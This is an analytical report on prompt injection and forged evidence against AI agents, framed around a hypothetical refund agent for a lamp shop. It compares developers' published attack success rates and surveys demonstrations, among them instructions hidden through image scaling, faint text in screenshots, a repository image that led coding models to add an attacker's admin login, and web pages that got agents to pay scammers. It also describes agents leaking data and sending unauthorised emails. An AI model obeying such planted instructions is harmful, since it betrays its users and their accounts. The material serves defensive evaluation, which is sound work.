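Asking another model to review the first model's answer helped more, but 35.3% to 76.7% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the models. In a smaller test on emergency videos, a reviewer that received only the pictures and captions accepted 42.1% of the false claims that the first model had rejected. The reviewer had the same incomplete evidence, so its agreement did not independently confirm the first model's answer.

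A customer seeking a refund could use the same method with two photos, one of a dented parcel on the doorstep and one of a broken lamp. Together they suggest that the courier broke the lamp, but the customer may have knocked it off a shelf a week after delivery.

### Checking the claim against records

The alternative is to check the claim the file is meant to support. Wu, Li and colleagues recommend comparing a payment screenshot with the ledger, a contract with the signed original, and an official notice with the issuing institution's records. A hospital can trace a scan to its own image archive. A photo of a public event needs confirmation from someone with separate access to the event. Five matching pictures from the same person don't count as five sources, because an image generator can keep objects and faces consistent across them.

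Much of the case for these checks is based on argument rather than testing. Wu, Li and colleagues state that they did not measure how well their proposed controls work. *Expenses fraud*, from ICAEW, a British accountants' institute, also puts proper review procedures ahead of spotting fakes by eye, but it offers professional opinion, not test results.

Some experiments support comparing pieces of evidence with one another. Every successful finding in the loan study came from mismatched numbers, and errors in addition exposed many AI-made receipts. But these checks rely on documents from the person making the claim, and a careful forger can make those documents agree. Ren and colleagues recommend confirming documents independently with the issuer when the decision is important, but they did not test this.

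*VisualMontage* offers indirect evidence that consulting a fuller record helps. Models accepted far fewer false claims when they received frames from the entire video. But these frames replaced the misleading set, so the result does not show that receiving the full record later would lead a model to reject a false claim it had already accepted.

How useful a record is also depends on which fact the agent needs to check. The refund agent can rely on the order history for what the account bought and at what price. The program described earlier takes the price from that history, so a forged receipt can't change the payment, though the shop must still protect the order database.

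Establishing that the photo shows the customer's own lamp is harder. The quarantined model can read the serial number in the photo, and ordinary code can compare it with the number the warehouse recorded for the shipment. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) proposes having language models write such plausibility checks as Python code, which staff could inspect before use. Comparing serial numbers would catch many photos of somebody else's broken lamp, but a match would not prove much, since a customer with an intact lamp also has the right number. The shop should treat a mismatch as a reason to ask a question, because the warehouse can record the wrong number and the model can misread a digit.

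Courier records can help the agent check the claim that the lamp arrived broken. A delivery photo of an undamaged box would cast doubt on the picture of the dented parcel, but a lamp can break inside an intact box. As with a call-back number, the agent must take the courier's contact details from the shop's own records, not from a tracking link in the customer's message.

No existing record shows whether the lamp's base is cracked, so the shop has to create a record by asking for the lamp back and having an employee examine it. A customer could still break a working lamp before returning it, but would gain little from the fraud because they would give up the lamp to get the refund.

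Return postage on every cheap lamp may cost too much, so the shop could ask customers to send back a random tenth of them. Someone who made 100 false claims, roughly as many as the man who faked photos of rotten fruit, would have a $0.9^{100}$ chance, or about 0.003%, of never having to return anything. This assumes that the shop chooses at random every time and that customers can't withdraw a claim without consequences. The rule would not stop a person who cheats once.

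## AI developers' own measurements of their agents

The lamp shop will probably rent its agent's model from a large developer, so it needs to know how often that model follows a stranger's instructions. Some developers publish measurements in a system card, a document released with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safety tests. A developer can run thousands of attacks on its own product with the safeguards on and off, which outsiders usually can't do, but the developer also chooses which attacks to run.

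Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Most of those below come from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September. Anthropic has since released two newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, was released on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists a section on prompt injection in that model's system card.

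### Computer use

The cards report either the share of all attempts that succeed or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, which grows with the number of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that a single attack on a computer-use agent succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Later cards describe a computer-use test with 14 scenarios, and successful attacks in 11 and 8 of them would give those two percentages. One scenario would therefore change the result by about seven points.

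The next table covers this surface through 2026. The attacker is Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human ideas. It practises on the test scenarios. All the models were "thinking", meaning they wrote out their reasoning before acting. Probes are one of Anthropic's safeguards.

| Model and date of figures | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, probes on | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts, safeguards on |
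|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | 17.8% | – | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, July | 7.14% | 5.11% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Opus 5, July | 0.54% | 0.25% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Fable 5.1, September | 0.07% | 0.07% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Fable 5.1's rate of 0.07% comes from two successful attacks in 2,800 attempts, and Anthropic doesn't consider it distinguishable from Opus 5's rate. The drop since February is far too large to be due to chance, although a change in the attacker could explain part of it.

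Opus 5's resistance to attack also depends on its settings. In September, 0.18% of attempts succeeded with thinking on and 3.57% with thinking off. The July card had listed 0.39% with thinking off, but Gray Swan later discovered that thinking had been on in those runs too. A company that turns thinking off to save money would have a noticeably weaker defence than the headline figure suggests.

### Browsers

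Anthropic built a browser test for products such as Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Each scenario contains an attack that the agent will encounter, either in a screenshot or in the text of a page. The attacker gets ten attempts per scenario, and ordinary code checks whether the injection worked. "Auto mode" is Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards.

| Model | Test | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
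|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | July | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | July | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | July | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | July | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Fable 5 | September | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |
| Fable 5.1 | September | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Opus 5 | September | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
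| Sonnet 5 | September | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The zero that prompted The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was for Opus 5 combined with auto mode, not for the model alone. Mythos 5 also reached zero with auto mode, after failing in more than half the scenarios without it. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, the true share that an attacker could break within ten attempts might still be as high as about 2.3%. They aren't a random sample, so the true share could be higher still.

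The two sets of browser figures also can't be compared with older ones. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that 8.0% of browser attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with its existing safeguards and 1.4% with new ones. Those tests used different scenarios and attacks, so Opus 4.8's 31.5% doesn't show that the models got worse in between.

### Training, probes and action checks

Anthropic trains the model itself to resist injections through reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries things and learns from a score. The training places injections in simulated web pages and rewards the model for recognising and refusing them. The effect of this training is always present, so the columns without safeguards already include it.

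Probes inspect what each tool returns before the model acts on it. Like the probe in ARGUS, they normally read a model's internal activations, which adds little computation because the model has to produce those activations anyway. If a probe flags something that looks like an injected instruction, the product can intervene.

Auto mode adds a classifier that examines the agent's proposed tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and this classifier independently, which would make the combination very strong. But the browser results cover only agents with both layers or neither, so they don't show how often the two miss the same attacks.

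The probes seem to help less in computer use than in coding on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, possibly because coding injections arrive as text while computer-use injections arrive in screenshots. In the September tests, the probes cut successful attempts on Fable 5 by 75% in coding and 23% in computer use. In July, the cuts for Opus 4.8 were 70% and 28%. Sonnet 5 with thinking off shows the opposite pattern.

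Neither the July nor the September card gives a false alarm rate for these safeguards in its prompt injection tests, or the share of ordinary tasks an agent still completes with auto mode on. This omission is serious because the academic tests of WARD and DeAction showed that a guard can reach a low attack success rate by stopping a lot of harmless work, and a buyer can't tell from these cards whether auto mode does this.

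### Repeated attempts on the Gray Swan benchmarks

Gray Swan also sells, or lends, developers a common yardstick. Its older benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, gave rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5 these were 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance and attempts were independent, the rates would have been

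$$1-0.953^{10}\approx 38\%,\qquad 1-0.953^{100}\approx 99\%.$$

The first prediction is slightly too high and the second is far too high. The likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over targets of very different difficulty. Suppose that 63% of the targets each give way to 7.46% of attempts and the other 37% never give way. The average after $k$ attempts is then

$$0.63\times\left(1-0.9254^{k}\right),$$

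which is 4.7% for one attempt, 34.0% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. Two adjustable numbers have reproduced three published ones almost exactly. Other mixtures would fit too, and some of the 37% might fall on the thousandth attempt, so this doesn't prove that any target is unbreakable.

The direction of the error is general. If the chance of success $p$ varies between targets, then

$$1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right]\le 1-\left(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\right)^k,$$

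where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over targets. The easy targets fall early, and later attempts are mostly wasted on hard ones. An attacker who learns between attempts pushes the other way.

The average can overstate or understate the risk to a single company. In the example, a shop whose agent is one of the breakable targets faces a 54% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, well above the 34% average, while a shop with one of the other agents faces no chance of one. A shop can't tell from the published rate which kind of agent it has.

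By July 2026 Claude models had come close to the maximum score on Agent Red Teaming, and Anthropic had replaced it with Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Gray Swan built the new benchmark with several model developers, including Anthropic, and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. People in public contests wrote injections against leading models, and Gray Swan kept those that worked on several of them. The attacks' goals include leaking private data, deleting files and making unintended payments.

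The July card reports results from 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Among other developers' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate, 16.5%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, and a single attempt on it succeeded 3.1% of the time. If all 15 attempts had that same chance of success and were independent, the rate would have been about 38%, so OpenAI's model shows the same gap between measured and calculated rates as Opus 4.5.

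The September version had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1's rate was 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% within 15. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others had between 24% and 53%. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 4.8%, more than double its July rate, although only the attacks and some of the surrounding software had changed. Because rates can change this much between cards for reasons unrelated to the model, only comparisons within one card are safe.

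The gap between Claude and the other models within a single system card is probably real. Gray Swan tested Claude without safeguards specific to prompt injection, whereas the public versions of other models may have had some. Anthropic also leaves out models that were targets in the contests, because attackers had tailored attacks to them. However, the test uses a fixed set of attacks. Fable 5.1 was easiest to mislead in computer use, where the agent depends on images. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools.

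### One model and two attackers

Coding agents rarely need to look at photographs, but Anthropic's coding tests give the clearest measure of how much the choice of attacker matters. In September Gray Swan ran its existing Shade attacker and a stronger one, trained for longer on more varied attacks. Both had practised on the 40 scenarios used in the test, and both made 200 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with thinking on.

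| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 obeyed 91% of the stronger attacker's attempts, up from 3% with the older one. Even with probes on, at least one attempt succeeded in each of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because a real attacker wouldn't know the exact deployment and would be more likely to be detected after many attempts. That is a fair caveat about the absolute numbers, but the older attacker was also supposed to be a demanding adaptive test, and in July its success rate against Opus 5 was only 0.56%. A low success rate for one automated attacker therefore reflects that attacker's limits as much as the model's resistance.

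Fable 5.1's figures also include answers from an older model, Opus 4.8. When a classifier detects a request that may involve hacking, the product passes it to Opus 4.8 to answer. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so every success came through Opus 4.8.

In the browser test, Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts and accounted for 20 of the 29 successes. That works out to a success rate of about 17% when Opus 4.8 answered and under 1% when Fable 5.1 did. The switch, a safeguard against misuse by the user, had made the agent more vulnerable to third parties. An attacker might trigger it deliberately by mentioning hacking in an injection, though Anthropic doesn't report a test of this.

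The result of zero in 2,826 may also overstate Fable 5.1's resistance. The classifier presumably diverted the requests with the most openly malicious text, so Fable 5.1 may have received only the milder attacks. To measure how well it resists the others, Anthropic would have to run the same attacks without diverting any requests.

### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

OpenAI has described its method in more detail than its results. In a December 2025 post on Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, it explained how it trains a language model to attack that agent. The attacker writes a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before producing a final version. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for attacks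 that work.

The simulator is important because attacks rarely succeed, and success may come only after dozens of steps. The attacker would learn little from being told only that an attack failed, but a record of the agent's reasoning shows how close the attack came. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before they do. It then trains the agent against these attacks and uses the records to improve its other safeguards.

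In OpenAI's example, an attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the planted email and instead sends the user's resignation to the company's chief executive. OpenAI reported that the updated agent noticed the injection, but the post gave no success rates from before or after the update. It therefore shows that the method finds serious attacks, but not how many remain.

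OpenAI also acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, comparing it to scams against people, and therefore advises limiting what a deceived agent can do. The Decoder contrasts that acknowledgment with Opus 5's zero successful attacks, but the two are compatible because a system can resist every attack in a set of 129 scenarios and still fall to a new one. The stronger coding attacker demonstrated this on another surface less than six weeks later.

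### What other developers disclose

VentureBeat compared the injection tests that four developers had published in spring 2026, before GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 came out.

| Developer and models | Injection tests published | Rates for repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use and browser | Yes, up to 200 attempts |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors, using known attacks | No, a single score |
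| Google, Gemini 3 series | None | No |
| Meta, Llama models and safety tools | AgentDojo, 97 tasks | No |

Connectors link an agent to the user's other services, such as mail. A good score against known attacks on connectors is weak evidence that an agent can resist attacks in screenshots, and a single score doesn't show whether an attack would succeed on the tenth attempt. Google had published no figure for Gemini. Gray Swan's benchmark partly fills such gaps because it tests models from developers that publish nothing comparable.

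Publishing a hijacking rate can hurt a developer's reputation more than withholding one. Anthropic's disclosure produced headlines about an agent that attackers hijacked 31% of the time, while a developer that released no rate gave journalists nothing to quote. A missing rate shouldn't count as a good one, so the lamp shop could ask every supplier for the same numbers: the hijacking rates for one attempt and for a hundred, measured with safeguards on and on the surface the shop will use, and the false alarm rate.

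### Commercial agents beside small open models

AdaptiveVPI reports that its adaptive attacks compromised agents built on a small open model in about 92% of runs, while Anthropic reports rates from 0% to a few percent for its recent browser agents. Differences between the models certainly explain part of this gap. Recent Claude models are much larger and have had more training against injection, and even the older Opus 4.8, running without safeguards, resisted most browser attacks.

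The attacks differ too. A test built around injected instructions may include few innocent-looking pop-ups like those in AdaptiveVPI, which the attacker could also revise against the defence in use. In the September browser test, Anthropic's attackers wrote their injections against Opus 4.7 and used them unchanged on later models. Auto mode's result of zero in 110 scenarios therefore doesn't measure how well it would resist an attacker who had practised against it.

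Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of the few models for which both kinds of measurement are available. Anthropic reported that 12.0% of browser attacks on it succeeded without safeguards and 2.4% with its improved safeguards. In Zhang, Baroian and colleagues' pooled adaptive test, at least one attack worked in 97.6% of banking cases. These figures can both be right because Anthropic counted the share of attacks that worked, while the academics counted the share of cases in which any attack worked. The academics' figure is closer to what a patient attacker can achieve, and Anthropic's is closer to what a shop would see from casual attackers.

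An average success rate also understates the danger from a good attack. An average of 0.1% may combine many injections that never work with a few that work nearly every time, and an attacker will send one of those few. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so an effective injection could have far more victims than the one that the average suggests.

The evidence on images is more limited than the number of tables suggests. The computer-use test relies on screenshots but has only 14 scenarios. The browser tests mix screenshots with page text, and Anthropic doesn't report separate rates for them. The cards also don't report how many attacks used anything other than readable words, such as altered pixels or picture puzzles. A customer's photograph of a printed card is closest to the computer-use test, because in both cases the instruction reaches the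 model as part of an image, but the shop's agent would be reading a photo instead of operating a desktop.

None of these tests delivers an attack through sound. Attack success rates for hidden commands and background speech still come from academic work, mostly on older models. A shop that wants a commercial voice agent on its phone line would have to measure the risk itself, for example by playing spoken instructions to the agent during test calls.

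## Demonstrations on released products and attacks found in use

Developers' tests concentrate on the model, but a released product also includes software that resizes pictures, takes screenshots and approves tool calls, and a flaw in any of it can expose the user. Security researchers look for such flaws by attacking the products themselves, and a successful demonstration proves that a product can fail even if no criminal has tried the attack. Other investigators search web pages and mail for attacks that criminals have already launched, though these may never have worked on an agent. News coverage often confuses demonstrations with criminal attacks. TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware*, for example, covered a demonstration by the security firm Trail of Bits under a headline about hackers hiding malware in images.

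### A picture that changes when software shrinks it

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025) describes a demonstration in which a user gave an innocent-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, and the agent sent the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address.

The full-size picture contained no readable instruction. Software shrank it before the model received it, which is a routine step, and the shrinking itself revealed the text. Resizing software computes each pixel of the smaller picture as a weighted sum of nearby pixels in the larger one:

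$$y=\sum_i w_i x_i.$$

The $x_i$ are the values of the nearby pixels and the $w_i$ are fixed weights, some much larger than others. An attacker who changes mainly the heavily weighted pixels can control the small picture while leaving most of the large one unchanged. In the simplest method, the software keeps one pixel from each block and ignores the rest. Shrinking a picture to a quarter of its width and height keeps one pixel in 16, so an attacker can replace the whole small picture by changing about 6% of the pixels in the large one.

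The user couldn't see the hidden text because Gemini CLI showed no preview of what the model received. Google's Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model got the smaller one. A filter that scanned the full-size upload would also have missed the text. The agent should still have had to ask for confirmation, but it reached the calendar through Zapier, a service that connects it to other apps, and Zapier's default settings approved every tool call automatically. The researchers also got hidden text to the model through Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, another company's agent.

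Google acknowledged the research but called it a risk for users who switch off safeguards, not a flaw in the default configuration, according to a short summary by AllMind AI, a site that analyses company news for investors. That is accurate about Gemini CLI's own defaults, but a user who accepts Zapier's defaults may not realise that they have turned confirmation off. Trail of Bits describes no change by Google. The firm advises developers to limit upload size instead of shrinking images, show users exactly what the model receives, and require confirmation before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action.

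The lamp shop could shrink each customer's photo itself, to a size the model's service won't shrink again, then run its filters on that copy and send it to the agent. Phone calls may need similar precautions, since *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a follow-up talk at Black Hat Europe, lists audio transformations among the other preparation steps that an attacker could exploit.

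### Faint text in a screenshot

Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, an October 2025 post for the rival browser maker Brave, Chaikin and Sahib describe hiding instructions in a picture as pale blue text on a yellow background, which a person could hardly see. Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. The model could then use the browser's tools in accounts where the user was logged in. A filter that cleans the text in a page's code can't catch this attack, because the instructions exist only as pixels.

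Brave reported this flaw to Perplexity on October 1 and published the details on October 21. Its timeline lists no reply or fix. Perplexity did respond to an earlier Brave report about text hidden in web pages. In one example from that report, a Reddit post made Comet fetch a one-time password from Gmail and disclose it. Perplexity patched the earlier flaw within days of the report in July 2025, but the patch was incomplete, according to Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions*. Perplexity maintained that it had fixed the flaw and knew of no compromised data, according to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*.

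The October post also covers Fellou, another AI browser, which showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed instructions written openly on a page. The user only had to ask the browser to visit the site. A defence that checks for hidden instructions would therefore have missed this attack. Chaikin and Sahib recommend keeping an agent's browsing separate from the user's ordinary browsing and starting it only when the user explicitly asks.

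### A picture in a code repository

In July 2026, DeepKeep, a company that sells AI security, demonstrated an attack that doesn't require the user to upload anything. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes how DeepKeep put a picture containing instructions in a public code repository. A developer then asked a model to use the repository to add a basic information page to a website. The model also added a member login system with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker full access. The developer received no sign of this addition.

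In one version of the attack, the instructions were white or nearly white text on a white background. In the other, DeepKeep skewed or distorted the text. Both got past scanners that extract the words from an image and check them with a text filter, because the scanners recovered nothing useful but the models could still read the instructions. According to Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, all four models tested (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5) obeyed the instructions in both versions. DeepKeep informed OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither Davison nor Antipov reports a reply or a change to either company's products.

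DeepKeep states that the models would have refused the same commands as plain text. In the Pictionary experiments, by contrast, models were less likely to follow an instruction in a picture than the same instruction in text. Both results can be true, because the Pictionary instructions were harmless, while DeepKeep's were openly malicious, the kind that training and filters catch most easily in text. DeepKeep also found that success rates varied between models, but neither article gives the rates, so the demonstration can't show which effect is stronger. All four models are older than the Claude models that did well in Anthropic's 2026 computer-use tests, and current models might respond differently.

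### Web pages that ask agents for money

Criminals have also started to write web pages aimed at AI agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (summer 2026) describes a website posing as documentation for a Python library. Its makers filled the page with search terms so that a coding agent looking for the library would find it. Text hidden from human visitors presented buying a $3 licence key as the way to fix an error, and the page offered payment by card or cryptocurrency. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories that link to similar sites.

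Zscaler's researchers built an agent that could browse and pay with no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four models paid: two older Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test shows which models would pay without the safeguards a real agent may have, such as a spending limit or a requirement for a person's approval.

The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the amount the page requested, so they may have come from earlier scams. Outsiders can't look up the card payments, so an agent may have paid by card. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that the attacks caused financial losses, but Zscaler did not show this.

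The attackers probably chose the low price of $1 to $5 deliberately. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, suspects that they wanted to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. A cap on each payment therefore gives little protection here, and would have done little against the durian fraud. Banker recommends human approval for every payment. An agent that can pay only recipients its owner has already approved would also resist the attack, and would interrupt the owner less often.

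A second website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing models to rank it as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when the researchers also gave them the real DeBank site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other sites for comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given nothing else. The sample is small, but the results fit the earlier advice to compare a claim with a trusted record.

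### Phishing mail and tools for sale

Phishing emails can now target both the person and the assistant that summarises the inbox. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda described in October 2026. The email had a password-protected attachment for the human reader, and hidden instructions that could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent in case the person overlooked it. Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden text that told the assistant to add a fake priority task for changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's report gives no case of an assistant following the hidden instructions.

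Some criminals target email filters instead of assistants. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* covers research by Sublime Security on invisible text meant to make AI filters classify a scam as safe. VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* summarises a March 2026 report by the research group Unit 42 on an attempt to get past an AI advertising reviewer. Unit 42 described the attempt as the first observed use of injection for this purpose.

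The intent behind such mail is easy to misread. Microsoft (2026) found a large phishing campaign full of invisible characters that researchers associate with prompt injection, but the sender was using them to break up words such as "funding" so that ordinary filters would miss those words. Treating the characters as proof of injection would have led to the whole campaign being wrongly counted as prompt injection. The analyst quoted in TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* allowed that hidden prompts in a phishing email might be noise or a false trail.

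Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools that criminals can rent if they can't write their own prompt injections. The tools are advertised on closed forums from about $150 a month and produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. The calendar tool has an advantage over ordinary phishing because some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so an assistant may read it without the user doing anything. Proofpoint describes the methods as experimental and doubts that an agent would process the text in one of the PDF files as the attacker intended. The company is also unsure how consistently agents would follow the hidden instructions, according to a July 30 news article, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026).

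### Why the attacks found so far are text

Google published the largest search in April 2026. It scanned several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a web archive with two to three billion pages per snapshot. Google used pattern matching to find pages with typical injection phrases, a Gemini model to classify the intent of each passage, and human reviewers to check the results. Most of the matches from a simple phrase search were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. The real injections included many pranks, attempts to promote a business and requests that AI systems stay away. Few were malicious, and most of those were crude.

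The four reports that give the most detail all describe text.

| Report | Where the instructions were | Form | Victims' AI systems reported to have obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zscaler | Web pages | Text in the page's code | None |
| Mascellino, on Barracuda | Phishing mail | Hidden or encoded text | None |
| Proofpoint | Mail, PDF files, calendar invitations, web pages | Hidden text | None |
| Google | Public web pages | Text | None |

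None of the four describes an instruction hidden in pixels or sound. The closest example to an image attack is an advertisement in Proofpoint's report. The instruction is in the picture's written description, which an agent reads as ordinary text.

Attackers have good reason to prefer text, because it is easy to produce and works on agents that can't process images. But the searches were also better at finding text. Google searched the text of pages for phrases, so it would have missed a photograph of a printed card. It also left out most social media, where people post many pictures. The lack of known image attacks is therefore weak evidence that nobody is using them.

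### Forged files that passed automated checks

There is firmer evidence of criminal use of forged media, including a guilty plea. The creator of the website OnlyFake admitted selling more than 10,000 pictures of fake identity documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*. Truță (2026) reports in *Creator of ‘OnlyFake’ Pleads Guilty in $1.2 Million Digital ID Fraud Scheme* that buyers could choose between a scan and a realistic photograph, and that the creator agreed to forfeit about $1.2 million.

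Prosecutors said customers mainly used the fake IDs to get past identity checks at financial institutions and cryptocurrency exchanges, according to SC Media's *Man pleads guilty to operating AI fake ID website OnlyFake*. The site operated from 2021 to 2024, and customers probably wouldn't have kept paying if the documents never worked. But the number sold doesn't show how many passed a check, or whether software or an employee approved them. Das and colleagues say the documents could get past identity checks on major platforms, but caution that public reports of document fraud vary in how much evidence they provide.

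The Hunan fruit-photo conviction shows that people can get refunds with AI-made pictures, but staff may have approved the claims, so it is not evidence that such pictures can get past software. Tan and colleagues cite 2025 reporting on other refund claims, but these remain allegations because platforms and service centres said they could not tell whether AI had altered the photos.

The clearest case of a cloned voice passing an automated check is still Joseph Cox's demonstration on his own Lloyds Bank account. The loss at Fideuram involved criminals, but neither report of it describes a cloned voice passing such a check. A criminal who did pass one would leave a log entry that looks like an ordinary login, so few such cases may ever be discovered.

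### Why these reports give no rate

Computing a success rate requires the number of successes and the number of attempts, and field reports rarely include either. Ten reported attacks could come from 100 attempts or 10,000. The unreported cases also aren't a random sample. Shops investigate claims when the photo looks wrong, so reported forgeries are probably cruder than the ones that succeed. If an agent buys a $3 key and then finishes its task, its user may have no reason to complain.

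Google's repeated scans are the best evidence of a trend. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google ran the same scan on each snapshot, so the rise isn't due to more thorough searching. But Google gave no absolute numbers, so detections could have risen from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The category also included people running experiments, and a search for familiar phrases would miss an attack that looks ordinary, such as a fake sign-in notice.

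Most of the companies behind these reports sell protection against the attacks they describe, and Brave competes with the browser it criticised. Their technical findings are still useful because other researchers can test the demonstrations and inspect the malicious pages, but their forecasts deserve more doubt. Proofpoint's admission that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research, not from real attacks, is more credible because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

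The lamp shop can estimate its fraud rate better from its own refunds than from any of these reports. If it asks a random tenth of refund customers to return their lamps and six of the first 300 arrive intact, about 2% of its claims are false, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 4.3%. It should separately count customers who refuse to return the lamp, because leaving them out could hide much of the fraud.
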